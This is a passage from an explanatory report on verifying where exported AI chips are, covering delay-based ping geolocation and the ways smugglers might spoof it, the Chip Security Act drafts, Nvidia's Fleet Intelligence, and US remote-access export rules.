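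At the vacuum speed, however, the Tokyo reading gives a limit of 1,400 km, which doesn't rule out Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka. The honest company would therefore fail the stricter test, although its chip is only about 400 km from the landmark. Based on limited experiments with real network times, IAPS expects such failures to be common, perhaps occurring in more than half of cases. The verifier can accept the assumption about fibre or pay for another landmark in Tokyo, which is the better choice when the suspect has a state's resources.

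### Why a long delay proves little

Delay can show that a chip is nearby but not that it is far away, because the holder can always add delay. The holder can send replies by a roundabout route or hold them back for a few milliseconds. Ordinary networks also add delay. IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 ms, slightly longer than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

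If the Singapore landmark measured 40 ms instead of 5 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km of it. That area includes both Hainan and Johor, so the measurement can't distinguish between them. A policy can therefore set a maximum reply time for clearing a chip, such as 13.3 ms if a Singapore landmark has to rule out Hainan. A slower reply leaves the chip's location unproved and may justify another test or an inspection, but it isn't evidence that anyone has moved the chip.

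Many geolocation systems also estimate a device's most likely position by comparing the delays measured from several landmarks with the delays usually seen at each distance. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version that uses past measurements to map where a device probably is relative to each landmark, then picks the place with the highest combined likelihood. These estimates are narrower than the physical limits, but a chip's holder can manipulate them. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delays moved a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

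A holder can also make a chip appear closer than such an estimate would allow by leasing dark fibre, which is unused optical cable that avoids the queues and detours of the public internet. IAPS estimates the cost at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or about $7,800 to $117,000 per month to connect Kaliningrad in Russia with Gdansk in Poland. That is little compared with the cost of a large cluster of AI chips. Dark fibre can defeat methods that expect ordinary internet delays, but not limits calculated from the speed of light in fibre or in a vacuum, because its signals still travel at the speed of light in fibre.

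### Binding the delay to the chip

The distance limit applies to whatever device produced the reply. A smuggler could leave a small computer in Johor to answer the landmark while the AI chip runs in Shenzhen. To prevent this, the landmark sends a nonce, the chip signs it with its attestation key, and the landmark stops its clock only when the signed reply arrives.

If the computer in Johor forwards the nonce to the chip in Shenzhen and returns the signature, the reply will miss the 13.3 ms limit. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the round trip takes at least 17 ms. Forwarding can't make a distant chip look near as long as the landmark times the signature itself. If the landmark times an ordinary ping and collects the signature separately, the computer in Johor can answer the ping immediately and fetch the signature afterward, so the measured time is no longer tied to the chip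 that signed.

The IETF warns of a similar substitution within a single server, where several components may each produce a signed report. If the components send their reports side by side, an attacker can replace a bad one with a good report from another device. Placing one signed report inside another binds them together.

Some published location tests omit this step. Alpay and Alpay located their rented B200 by timing connections to an open network port on the host, without any signature from the GPU. Their result shows that some machine near the data centre answered. This is useful to a customer who trusts the host not to run an intermediary, but much less useful to an officer who suspects the host of running one.

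Most GPUs can't communicate with a landmark directly, so the server's CPU has to do it for them. The follow-up *Location Verification for AI Chips* requires that the CPU pass on messages signed by the GPU and be unable to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely. Nvidia's optional location software similarly depends on a program the customer installs on the server, according to TechInformed. Newer products that combine the CPU and GPU limit how far apart the two can be.

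Signing also takes time, and every millisecond adds 150 km to the vacuum limit. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* estimates that a signature takes less than a millisecond. A verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but a holder who found a faster way to sign could then use the time saved to move the chip further away. This problem is much worse for physical fingerprints, which take seconds to compute.

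None of this evidence helps if the holder has copied the chip's secret key. Tee and Happel say focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes might extract one. AI Frontiers quotes James Petrie, a compute-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, as saying that Nvidia's secret key is on the chip and very hard to remove.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes AI hardware with stronger physical protection for the key. It also suggests having the device contact the landmark, instead of the other way around, and work out its own position, possibly without identifying itself to the landmark. The device could then sign a limited statement, such as that it is in an allowed area, without revealing its exact location. But the verifier would have to trust the device's clock and software as well as its key.

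### The 2024 design and the evidence for it

Researchers developed delay-based location mainly to check where cloud companies kept customers' data. Brass and Aarne adapted it to AI chips in 2024. Their central decision was to separate finding a chip anywhere in the world from showing that it is not in a restricted country. The first problem is hard, and the known methods are open to manipulation. The second is easier, because the verifier needs only one sufficiently quick reply from a landmark far enough from the border.

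In the system IAPS describes, chip makers would give each chip a unique key and add software for replying to landmark servers. The software could probably be added through an update, since Nvidia's and AMD's chips already contain suitable security modules. The landmarks would be ordinary servers, ideally inside data centres with direct, fast connections. A few would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, but places closer to China or Russia would need roughly one for each major city or subregion. IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks would cover the world, and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

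Later estimates are higher. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year. This matches Avellar and Grunewald's 2026 estimate for the landmark network of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chip software. Even $12.5 million a year is less than 1% of the US$1.52 billion order in Megaspeed's records, so cost is a weak argument against trying it.

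The follow-up *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the procedure in detail. The chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks within range of the chip's claimed location. Each landmark sends about 20 pings and keeps the shortest reply time, because congestion can only add delay. It then converts that time into a distance using a curve fitted to measurements between landmarks with known positions, set so that about 95% of those measurements fall below it. About one honest pair in twenty is therefore further apart than the curve allows, and a holder with dark fibre could deliberately make a chip seem closer than it is. A verifier who expects an attack should keep the speed-of-light limit as the maximum distance and treat the curve's distance as an estimate.

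The accuracy figures come from such estimates. The follow-up cites a European study that was accurate to about 100 km with 80 landmarks, and a US study with comparable results using 450. The US study, *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) by Sheng and colleagues, located internet addresses to within 100 km across a large part of the area tested. IAPS cites newer methods with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's campaign page for a bill that would require location checks, says the checks would be accurate to about 50 miles (80 km).

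These figures are good enough to tell Singapore from Hainan, but they give less confidence in telling Gdansk from Kaliningrad, which are about 100 km apart. A median error also means that half of the results are off by more than the stated figure. Testing 10,000 chips in one building would not average the errors away, because the replies travel over the same cables and would tend to be wrong in the same direction.

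A chip can be located much more precisely when landmarks are dense. When Alpay and Alpay sent signals out from the machine in Sofia, 30 of 48 reference servers answered, and the tightest limit on the machine's distance from any of them was 3,168 km. The limits were much tighter when probes in RIPE Atlas, a worldwide measurement network, sent signals to the machine instead. One probe got a reply from the B200's host in 0.79 ms, which puts the host at most 79 km away at fibre speed, or 118 km at vacuum speed. The V100's nearest reliable probe gave a limit of 298 km. In both tests the combined readings excluded all 11 false locations, but these were scattered around the world and probably much easier to exclude than a site just across a border.

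Developers have demonstrated the full idea, including the signed reply, on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports a successful demonstration with landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a service for running programs on Google's servers. The test shows that existing chips can take part and that a verifier can rent landmarks instead of building them. Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as rudimentary, and neither account gives an error figure or mentions an attempt to deceive it.

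Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more demanding trial of the company's own verification technology. A government-funded institute will choose the attacks without letting Lucid review them, and the plan includes publishing negative results. The attacks include forged attestations and hidden network routes, and one goal is to detect GPUs being moved without authorisation. Until results from such a trial are available, the evidence for delay-based location comes mostly from cooperative machines.

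IAPS expects its design to deter companies that fear being caught, and compares it to a spam filter that stops careless senders but not skilled ones. The comparison seems fair for methods that estimate a chip's position. A reply that meets the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum is stronger evidence, because even a skilled attacker needs the chip's key or control of a landmark to fake it.

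### Congested routes and silent chips

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traces a message from Moscow to New York that travelled about 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. In some countries, internet providers send even domestic traffic through foreign exchanges. The follow-up *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends repeating measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern appears. This reduces false alarms caused by temporary congestion, but not those caused by a data centre's normal route being long.

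*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* proposes a way to cancel out delays from network congestion. The landmark sends an ordinary ping to the server's address and then requests a signed reply from the chip. Both travel the same congested route, so the difference in their response times should reflect only the signing time. If the server is secretly forwarding requests to a chip elsewhere, the signed reply will take noticeably longer. But a holder can hide this difference by delaying the ordinary pings too. The landmark could check the pings against other machines on the same network, but an operator that runs the whole network could delay those as well.

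A chip that is switched off cannot respond. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. This gap is serious because smugglers often move chips before anyone installs them. According to Erich Grunewald in Transformer, they usually re-export chips through a shell company or distributor in a third country, and the company then disappears.

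If a central register required each chip to report from its declared site by a certain date, the verifier would know which chips had not reported, though not where they were. Some would have failed to report for innocent reasons, since secure data centres may have no outside connection and ordinary firewalls block the pings unless the owner lets them through. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund accepts that disconnected sites would need other evidence, such as inspections or certificates from a US company that controls the chips.

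### Nearby borders and dishonest landmarks

A landmark can exclude only places that are further away than its limit. Seoul is about 38 km from North Korea and 390 km from China, according to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. A landmark there would need a reply within 0.25 ms to exclude North Korea and 2.6 ms to exclude China. Microsoft's two Korean data-centre regions exchanged signals in about 10 ms, which gives a limit of 1,500 km and would exclude neither country. A landmark in one region therefore could not show that a chip in the other was outside North Korea and China, even though both regions are in South Korea.

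The same source calculates how close the landmark has to be to the chip. Suppose the border is 900 km from the landmark, which limits the round trip to 6 ms. If real traffic needs 0.03 ms for each kilometre it travels, six times as long as light takes in fibre, only chips within 100 km of the landmark will reply in time.

Putting landmarks very close to chips would make the evidence much more precise. If a server in the same building received a chip's reply in 0.1 ms, the chip would have to be within 15 km of the server. But the building may belong to the suspect, who could tamper with the landmark or move it along with the chips. The verifier would then need to inspect or guard the landmark, and would lose much of the convenience of checking from a distance.

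A dishonest landmark can undermine the method by reporting a short delay that never occurred. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent position by about 700 km. Honest landmarks may not expose the false report, because the chip's holder can delay replies to them. For example, if a corrupted server in Singapore reports a 5 ms delay for a chip that is really in Shanghai, a quick reply to an honest server in Taipei might contradict it, but the holder can prevent this by delaying every reply to Taipei. A cautious verifier would therefore require short readings from at least two landmarks with different operators.

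Sheng and colleagues designed *BFT-PoLoc* to keep working when some participants lie. It uses statistical methods that limit the influence of false measurements. The follow-up design recommends such methods and also suggests running landmarks inside secure enclaves that attest to their software. The enclaves would help against a remote intruder but offer less protection against the server's host, who has physical access, because vendors don't claim that current TEEs resist physical attacks.

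The verifier also has to know where each landmark is. In Alpay and Alpay's test of the B200, one of the 169 probes reported a reply in under a millisecond, which was impossible from its registered location. That location was evidently wrong. The error was obvious next to the other 168 readings, and Alpay and Alpay discarded that reading. A scheme that relied on one or two landmarks in each region would have too few readings to expose such an error this way. If the verifier rented those landmark servers, as the H100 demonstration did from Google, it would also have to trust the cloud company about where they were.

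## What do US export controls accept as proof that chips stayed put?

Export officers have mostly relied on documents to establish where chips are. An exporter that needs a licence declares where the chips will go and who will use them, and the buyer signs a matching end-user statement. Prosecutors can later compare these documents with what happened. But the exporter and buyer complete them before the chips move, so the documents can't show where the chips are now.

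In October 2026, Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, for *Should We Track AI Chips?* Feldgoise said BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' disclosures of their own breaches, and visits to buyers abroad, known as end-use checks. Only the visits reliably let an official see the hardware in person. Feldgoise also said the paper trail weakens after the first sale because a chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the end user, and each transaction is another opportunity to divert it.

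Chips can be diverted through a plausible end user. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Drug companies buy computing hardware, so an officer who checked only that the buyer existed and had a use for the chips might well have been satisfied.

Nobody knows how much the present system misses. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative journalism that chips equal to nearly 300,000 H100s had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Feldgoise notes that such estimates depend on the share of smuggling that goes undetected. The known cases imply a total of about 600,000 H100-equivalents if half of all smuggling is undetected,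 and about 3 million, well above Epoch AI's range, if 90% is.

BIS is small for the job of verifying that chips stayed put. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the whole agency for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough for its duties. They also describe the agency's technology as outdated and conclude that the most workable checks are ones private companies can carry out alongside BIS.

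Exporters already do some on-site checks. NVIDIA visits customers' sites to see whether its products are still where they are allowed to be, which it calls post-shipment verification. An exporter is well suited to this because it knows what it shipped, and its engineers should be able to tell a working server from an imitation. But it also profited from the sale and may hope to make another, so BIS can rely on these visits only if it trusts the exporter to report problems with a valuable customer.

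Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they considered likely to be diverted. A tracker works during transport, when a chip is switched off and can't answer a landmark server. But it tracks the package rather than the chip, and anyone who finds it can leave it behind.

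### Where BIS has already asked for more than paper

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirements to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also restricts remote access by Chinese companies. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if they meet certain reporting requirements. For a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, BIS will therefore accept a US parent and regular reports instead of reviewing a licence application.

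rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an earlier BIS authorisation for trusted data-centre operators, the National Validated End User programme. It was open only to applicants able to verify that their chips had not left the intended country, and BIS listed delay-based location verification, which times pings, as one possible way to do so. The programme was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and formally rescinded in the November rule. It is a precedent for the kind of evidence BIS might accept, but it doesn't show how well that evidence works.

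### The Chip Security Act's menu

The Chip Security Act would require evidence after export as well as before it. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced versions in the Senate and the House in May 2025. The Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for the most advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, when they go abroad. The name suggests a component, but an inspector with a clipboard would qualify. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July of that year, lists these options:

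- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the end user's approved destination;
- periodic certifications by a company with a US headquarters, or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that it has kept continuous and sufficiently secure control of them and operates them itself;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
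- other mechanisms that the Secretary determines can verify location "with significant confidence".

An audit gives good evidence of where the chips were on the day of the audit, but not on later days. A certification can cover the whole year, but it relies on the word of the company that has the chips. The reliability of a ping depends on the chip's key and the landmark. Offline sites can't be pinged, so they would have to use an audit or a certification.

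The certification option is open only to companies that keep continuous control of the hardware. A US cloud company that runs its own data centre in Johor could use it, but a US manufacturer that sells servers to a Malaysian company could not, because it no longer operates them. Commerce is therefore relying on a service provider's statement about its own hardware, which it accepts because US courts can punish the provider for lying.

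The July draft also states that the Act should not be read as directing the Secretary to mandate hardware for location verification, or to require mechanisms that could hinder what a chip can do, such as a kill switch (a way to disable the chip remotely) or geofencing (making it stop working outside an approved area). This wording doesn't ban such measures, and it leaves open whether Commerce could require a kill switch under other powers. The draft would exempt companies that only fabricate chips for others, and chips marketed for purposes other than AI data centres.

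Under the bill, an exporter could comply through audits alone if Commerce allowed it, and any pings could run on software that existing chips support. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* therefore overstates the change when it describes the bill as moving enforcement from licensing paperwork to trackers on the chips themselves.

### From the July draft to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The committee's text keeps the list of options but changes the claim that the evidence has to prove. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes much of that text.

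The July draft required mechanisms that "implement location verification". The March text requires mechanisms that enable "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern", as far as practicable and with techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. Showing that a chip hasn't reached one of those destinations is easier than showing exactly where it is. A chip's licence names a particular site, and a ping can't confirm that the chip is in one building in Johor rather than another, but it can often show that the chip isn't in China. Pings can roughly meet the new requirement, but a chip could move between two Malaysian companies and still pass such a test.

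The duty to report has become stricter. The July draft required a licence holder to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The March text requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. Under the July draft, an exporter could have left a chip that didn't respond unreported, since a lack of response is hardly credible information that somebody has smuggled it. Under the March text, a continued lack of response must be reported once that time has passed.

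Both rules would be due within a year of enactment, whereas the original bill allowed 180 days. Commerce would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so Rehman calculates that they might arrive four years after the Act. Commerce could act before any of these deadlines. The basic requirement would apply to chips when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so a chip that is already abroad and stays with its owner would seem to fall outside it.

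Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, also objects to the word "periodic" in the audit option because it allows visits at regular intervals, and an owner who knows the date of a visit can prepare for it. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced or short-notice visits alongside scheduled ones for this reason. The objection seems right, although Commerce could still require surprise visits under this wording when it writes the rules.

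In June 2026 an amendment before the U.S. House of Representatives would have required Commerce to collect feedback on whether the mechanisms would work at scale, and to report to Congress within 210 days on those it planned to propose. By October the full House had passed its annual defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

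The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that it contains the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports, and that it was to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December before final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The Chip Security Act was therefore not yet in force on 9 December. Negotiators can change a bill's terms after it leaves committee, so the March wording indicates what the law will require, but the final terms may differ.

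### What Fleet Intelligence shows, and to whom

On 30 November 2026, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It was introduced in 2025 and now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

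The tool's reported coverage of 100,000 GPUs is large for a location system, but Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than four times as many advanced AI chips, over 450,000, into China in 2024 and 2025 alone. The share of Nvidia's chips that the tool covers is unknown. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no total for its installed base, and that no outside party has checked the 100,000 figure. Nvidia also hasn't announced when providers must comply, which chip generations the requirement covers or what will happen to a provider that refuses.

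The chip's generation may matter a great deal. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed reports from the GPU, and Nvidia says only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs support this, according to Voltgrid News. If so, owners of H100s and H200s, from the older Hopper generation, would need some other kind of proof, even though those chips can sign reports in their confidential mode.

The operator holds the data, and BIS gets access through audits. Nvidia has not said whether it will share anything with BIS outside those audits. This resembles the passport model, in which the party under suspicion collects a result and shows it to whoever asks. BIS would rely on Nvidia to decide what counts as a good result, and on somebody to tell it when a chip stops producing one. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would make that failure reportable, but BIS would still rely on Nvidia's definition of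 a good result as long as Nvidia ran the tool.

Fleet Intelligence detects some kinds of diversion better than others. If a company like Megaspeed, the kind of business the requirement describes, moved a running cluster from Johor to Shenzhen, the chips should fail to verify at their declared site. But every chip would pass if the company kept the cluster in Johor and rented it to a Chinese company. A shell company that re-exports unopened servers would never install the software, so it would be caught only if somebody compared Nvidia's sales with the list of enrolled chips.

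Nvidia is also creating a position for a chief compliance officer, who will oversee its adherence to export controls and report to the chief executive and the board. This may make Nvidia's checks more reliable, though they still won't be independent.

### How CSET and IAPS rank the methods

Two research groups compared the possible checks in 2026. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, September) judged methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Security corresponds roughly to who could forge the evidence, and repeatability to whether a verifier can keep it up to date.

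CSET considered five categories of methods: on-site physical inspections, mailing chips to an inspector, showing them on video, tracking them with inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

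CSET compared inspections with pings in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This strongly supports using pings as the routine check, though the scenarios are based on assumptions rather than observed smuggling. Pings have the advantage because each additional inspection costs about as much as the last, while a network of landmarks can check another chip for almost nothing.

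The group concludes that the cost would be "feasible but non-trivial". Avellar and Grunewald's figure of up to $12.5 million a year for landmarks gives some idea of the scale. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government $12 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2031. That excludes what companies would spend on compliance.

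CSET thinks supporters of pings have paid too little attention to their limits. Voltgrid News, relying on a Tech Times account of CSET's work, reports that pings are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. Pings also don't show who is using a chip, and a well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. CSET still expects pings to help, because a chip that turns up outside its intended location gives BIS a lead to investigate, and smugglers have to spend money to avoid detection. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

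Avellar and Grunewald, writing for IAPS, looked for methods that BIS could introduce in about a year and arrived at a similar combination. Pings would be the first check, and an anomaly would lead to a video check or a visit. They would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports because the inspections take so much labour.

| Method | Chip Security Act, July 2025 draft | CSET | Avellar and Grunewald |
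|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Accepted, if periodic | Meets all four criteria; useful for following up leads | Effective but costly; best for high-risk exports |
| Pings | Accepted, through a trusted landmark | Meets all four criteria; most cost-effective | Cheap first check; little use in shipping or storage |
| Video inspection | Only if the Secretary approves it | Falls short on security | Cheaper than a visit, but easier to stage |
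| Chips sent to an inspector | Only if the Secretary approves it | Falls short on security | Proposed, as random return requests |

Sources disagree about video because they consider different uses for it. Avellar and Grunewald accept that an owner could stage a walkthrough or generate the images with AI, but they include video because it costs less than a flight and lets an auditor direct the camera. CSET's standard is that a method must be secure enough to serve as the required proof, which video is not. An officer can consistently use a video call to decide which sites to visit and still refuse to close a case on the strength of one.

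Return requests have a similar weakness. A smuggler with the chip in Shenzhen could remove it from its server and fly it to the US embassy in Kuala Lumpur within the one or two days that Avellar and Grunewald would allow. The smuggler could not do this for hundreds of chips at once without stopping much of the cluster, so the method works better when the verifier asks for many chips.

### Who keeps the list and runs the servers

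A measured location is of little use without a record of where the chip should be. If a ping places a chip near Jakarta, the chip could be smuggled or legal, depending on which destination BIS approved. The exporter knows the original destination but may not know the current one after two resales.

CSET therefore wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and reporting when the chip is somewhere else, even after it has changed hands several times. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. The think tank CNAS (2025) had recommended part of this system a year earlier, with companies notifying BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. The July draft of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and end user. This is still optional in the March version, and Rehman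 argues that it should be mandatory.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. If Nvidia ran them, it would be checking whether its own customers had broken the law, and it could lose sales if it found that a large customer had. A chip's owner would have an even more obvious conflict. BIS could run the servers itself, but it lacks the staff and technology, and foreign customers might dislike sending data directly to a US enforcement agency.

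Using a third party still requires trust, because whoever runs the landmarks could falsify results, and a smuggler could try to bribe or hack them. BIS would have to trust its own certification and keep checking the operator's work. It could introduce such a scheme gradually. CSET recommends letting each responsible company choose its own method at first, provided that it meets the four criteria, and imposing a single method only after a period of testing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited auditors could carry out inspections, but no system for accrediting them exists yet.

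### What the Super Micro case does to inspection

CSET and Avellar and Grunewald both rely on physical inspections when ping results are questionable. The Super Micro indictment shows how such an inspection can fail through the alleged use of replica servers. The defendants allegedly staged the replicas in a warehouse and removed and reattached labels to hide what they had done, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece in favour of the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that one of the defendants is a co-founder of the company. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

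The alleged method defeats an ordinary inventory check. Suppose that 100 of a site's 10,000 chips are missing. An inspector who picks 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing ones. But if every missing chip has a convincing replica with the right label, even checking all 10,000 labels won't reveal that any are missing.

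A replica would fail the cryptographic identity check that Avellar and Grunewald suggest for powered-on chips. Running the check during a visit would also put an inspector beside the machine, which remote attestation does not do. The inspector would still have to make sure that the signed reply came from the server in the room and not over a cable from somewhere else.

The warehouse is harder to check because servers in storage have no reason to be running. Their owner can use that to explain why none of them replies to a landmark or can sign anything during a tour. In the alleged scheme, pings alone would have gone unanswered, and before the committee's March text, a missing reply had no consequences. An inspector can insist on opening and starting a random sample of the stored machines, but this takes longer than reading labels, which is one reason to save it for exports that already look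 suspicious.

Unannounced inspections would also help, because a smuggler needs time to build, label and arrange replicas. Rehman's complaint about periodic audits therefore matters in practice, since a smuggler who knows the inspection date can have the replicas ready by then.

The case also raises a problem for the certification option. Super Micro is an American company, and prosecutors say that one of its co-founders was part of the scheme. The option's requirement of continuous control would have excluded servers that Super Micro had sold to others, so the company's certification would not necessarily have counted for them. But although a US headquarters establishes which courts a company must answer to, it doesn't show BIS that everyone in the company is honest.

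### The dispute over feasibility and security

Industry groups have opposed the Chip Security Act partly because they say tracking chips is impractical. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the proposal doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. The objection has some merit, since chips pass through several owners, sit in warehouses and run in buildings with no outside connection. The July draft partly addresses it by letting offline sites use audits, and CSET's central register would address changes of owner, but neither makes pings useful for chips in crates.

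Nvidia sells chips that take part in ping checks, so the claim that pings can't work at all has become hard to defend. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible. Eighteen days later, Nvidia announced that it would require location verification from some of its customers. Nvidia could still consistently hold that it can build such a system and that a determined smuggler could beat it.

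Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes an engineer who expects that people who want to keep using the chips will easily defeat location checks. Supporters answer that a check can be worth having even if some people evade it. Avellar and Grunewald judge a check by whether it makes evasion more expensive, which even a beatable check can do. But the two sides are partly talking about different uses. A check that catches one smuggler in three is a good source of leads but poor grounds for relaxing controls on a buyer. The July draft contemplates such a relaxation, as it calls for recommendations on allowing more flexible exports of chips that carry approved mechanisms.

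Cost is a weaker objection for AI chips than for most other chips. Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon told Semiconductor Engineering about a 2020 study of embedding location tracking, with final programming in isolated secure rooms. The study found that the tracking would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, and Infineon decided against it. Rebuilding.tech values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each, so an extra $3 would add about 0.01% to the price. The added cost for an AI chip could be much higher than $3 and still be a small share of its price, and a software check on existing hardware would avoid most manufacturing costs.

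Critics also fear a repeat of the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that location checks involve no decryption keys. This is persuasive on the narrow point of decryption, because a key that identifies a chip doesn't let anyone read the owner's data. But the server also needs software that answers messages from outside, which attackers could try to exploit. The July draft would have Commerce study whether stronger mechanisms introduce new vulnerabilities, and give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

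On surveillance, the Action Fund argues that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, with no live feed to government agencies. That describes the reporting duty in the July draft well, but it fits the March text less well, because a company would also have to report chips whose location it couldn't confirm. Both versions also allow Commerce to keep its own record of where every covered chip is and who uses it. A foreign customer therefore has reason to expect that the US government could learn where its data centres are, though perhaps not in real time.

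CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the questions of whether such customers would accept this and whether technical controls can substitute for enforcement by institutions. Nvidia's requirement will be an early test of customer acceptance, because it applies only to providers outside the United States, which could in principle buy from someone else. The July draft allows for that possibility by having Commerce assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are. If foreign chips became common enough to undermine the Act, and a further export rule failed to solve the problem, the Secretary could waive any of the Act's requirements after seven days' notice to Congress.

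## What do export controls accept about a chip's power and its users?

A company in Beijing can train a model on a chip in Johor by renting computing power over the internet, without moving any hardware. BIS long held that export controls did not cover computing capacity supplied through a cloud, and advised so in 2009 and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import an Nvidia chip could therefore rent one abroad.

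The November 2026 rule closes part of that gap. Since 19 November, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips has needed a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's computing power). These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Iran and North Korea.

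The rule applies to data centres in any foreign country because it depends on where the customer is headquartered. A site in Norway that rents a large cluster to a Chinese company needs the same licence as one in Johor. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the rule as restricting exports to data centres in the embargoed countries.

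### How many chips reach the threshold

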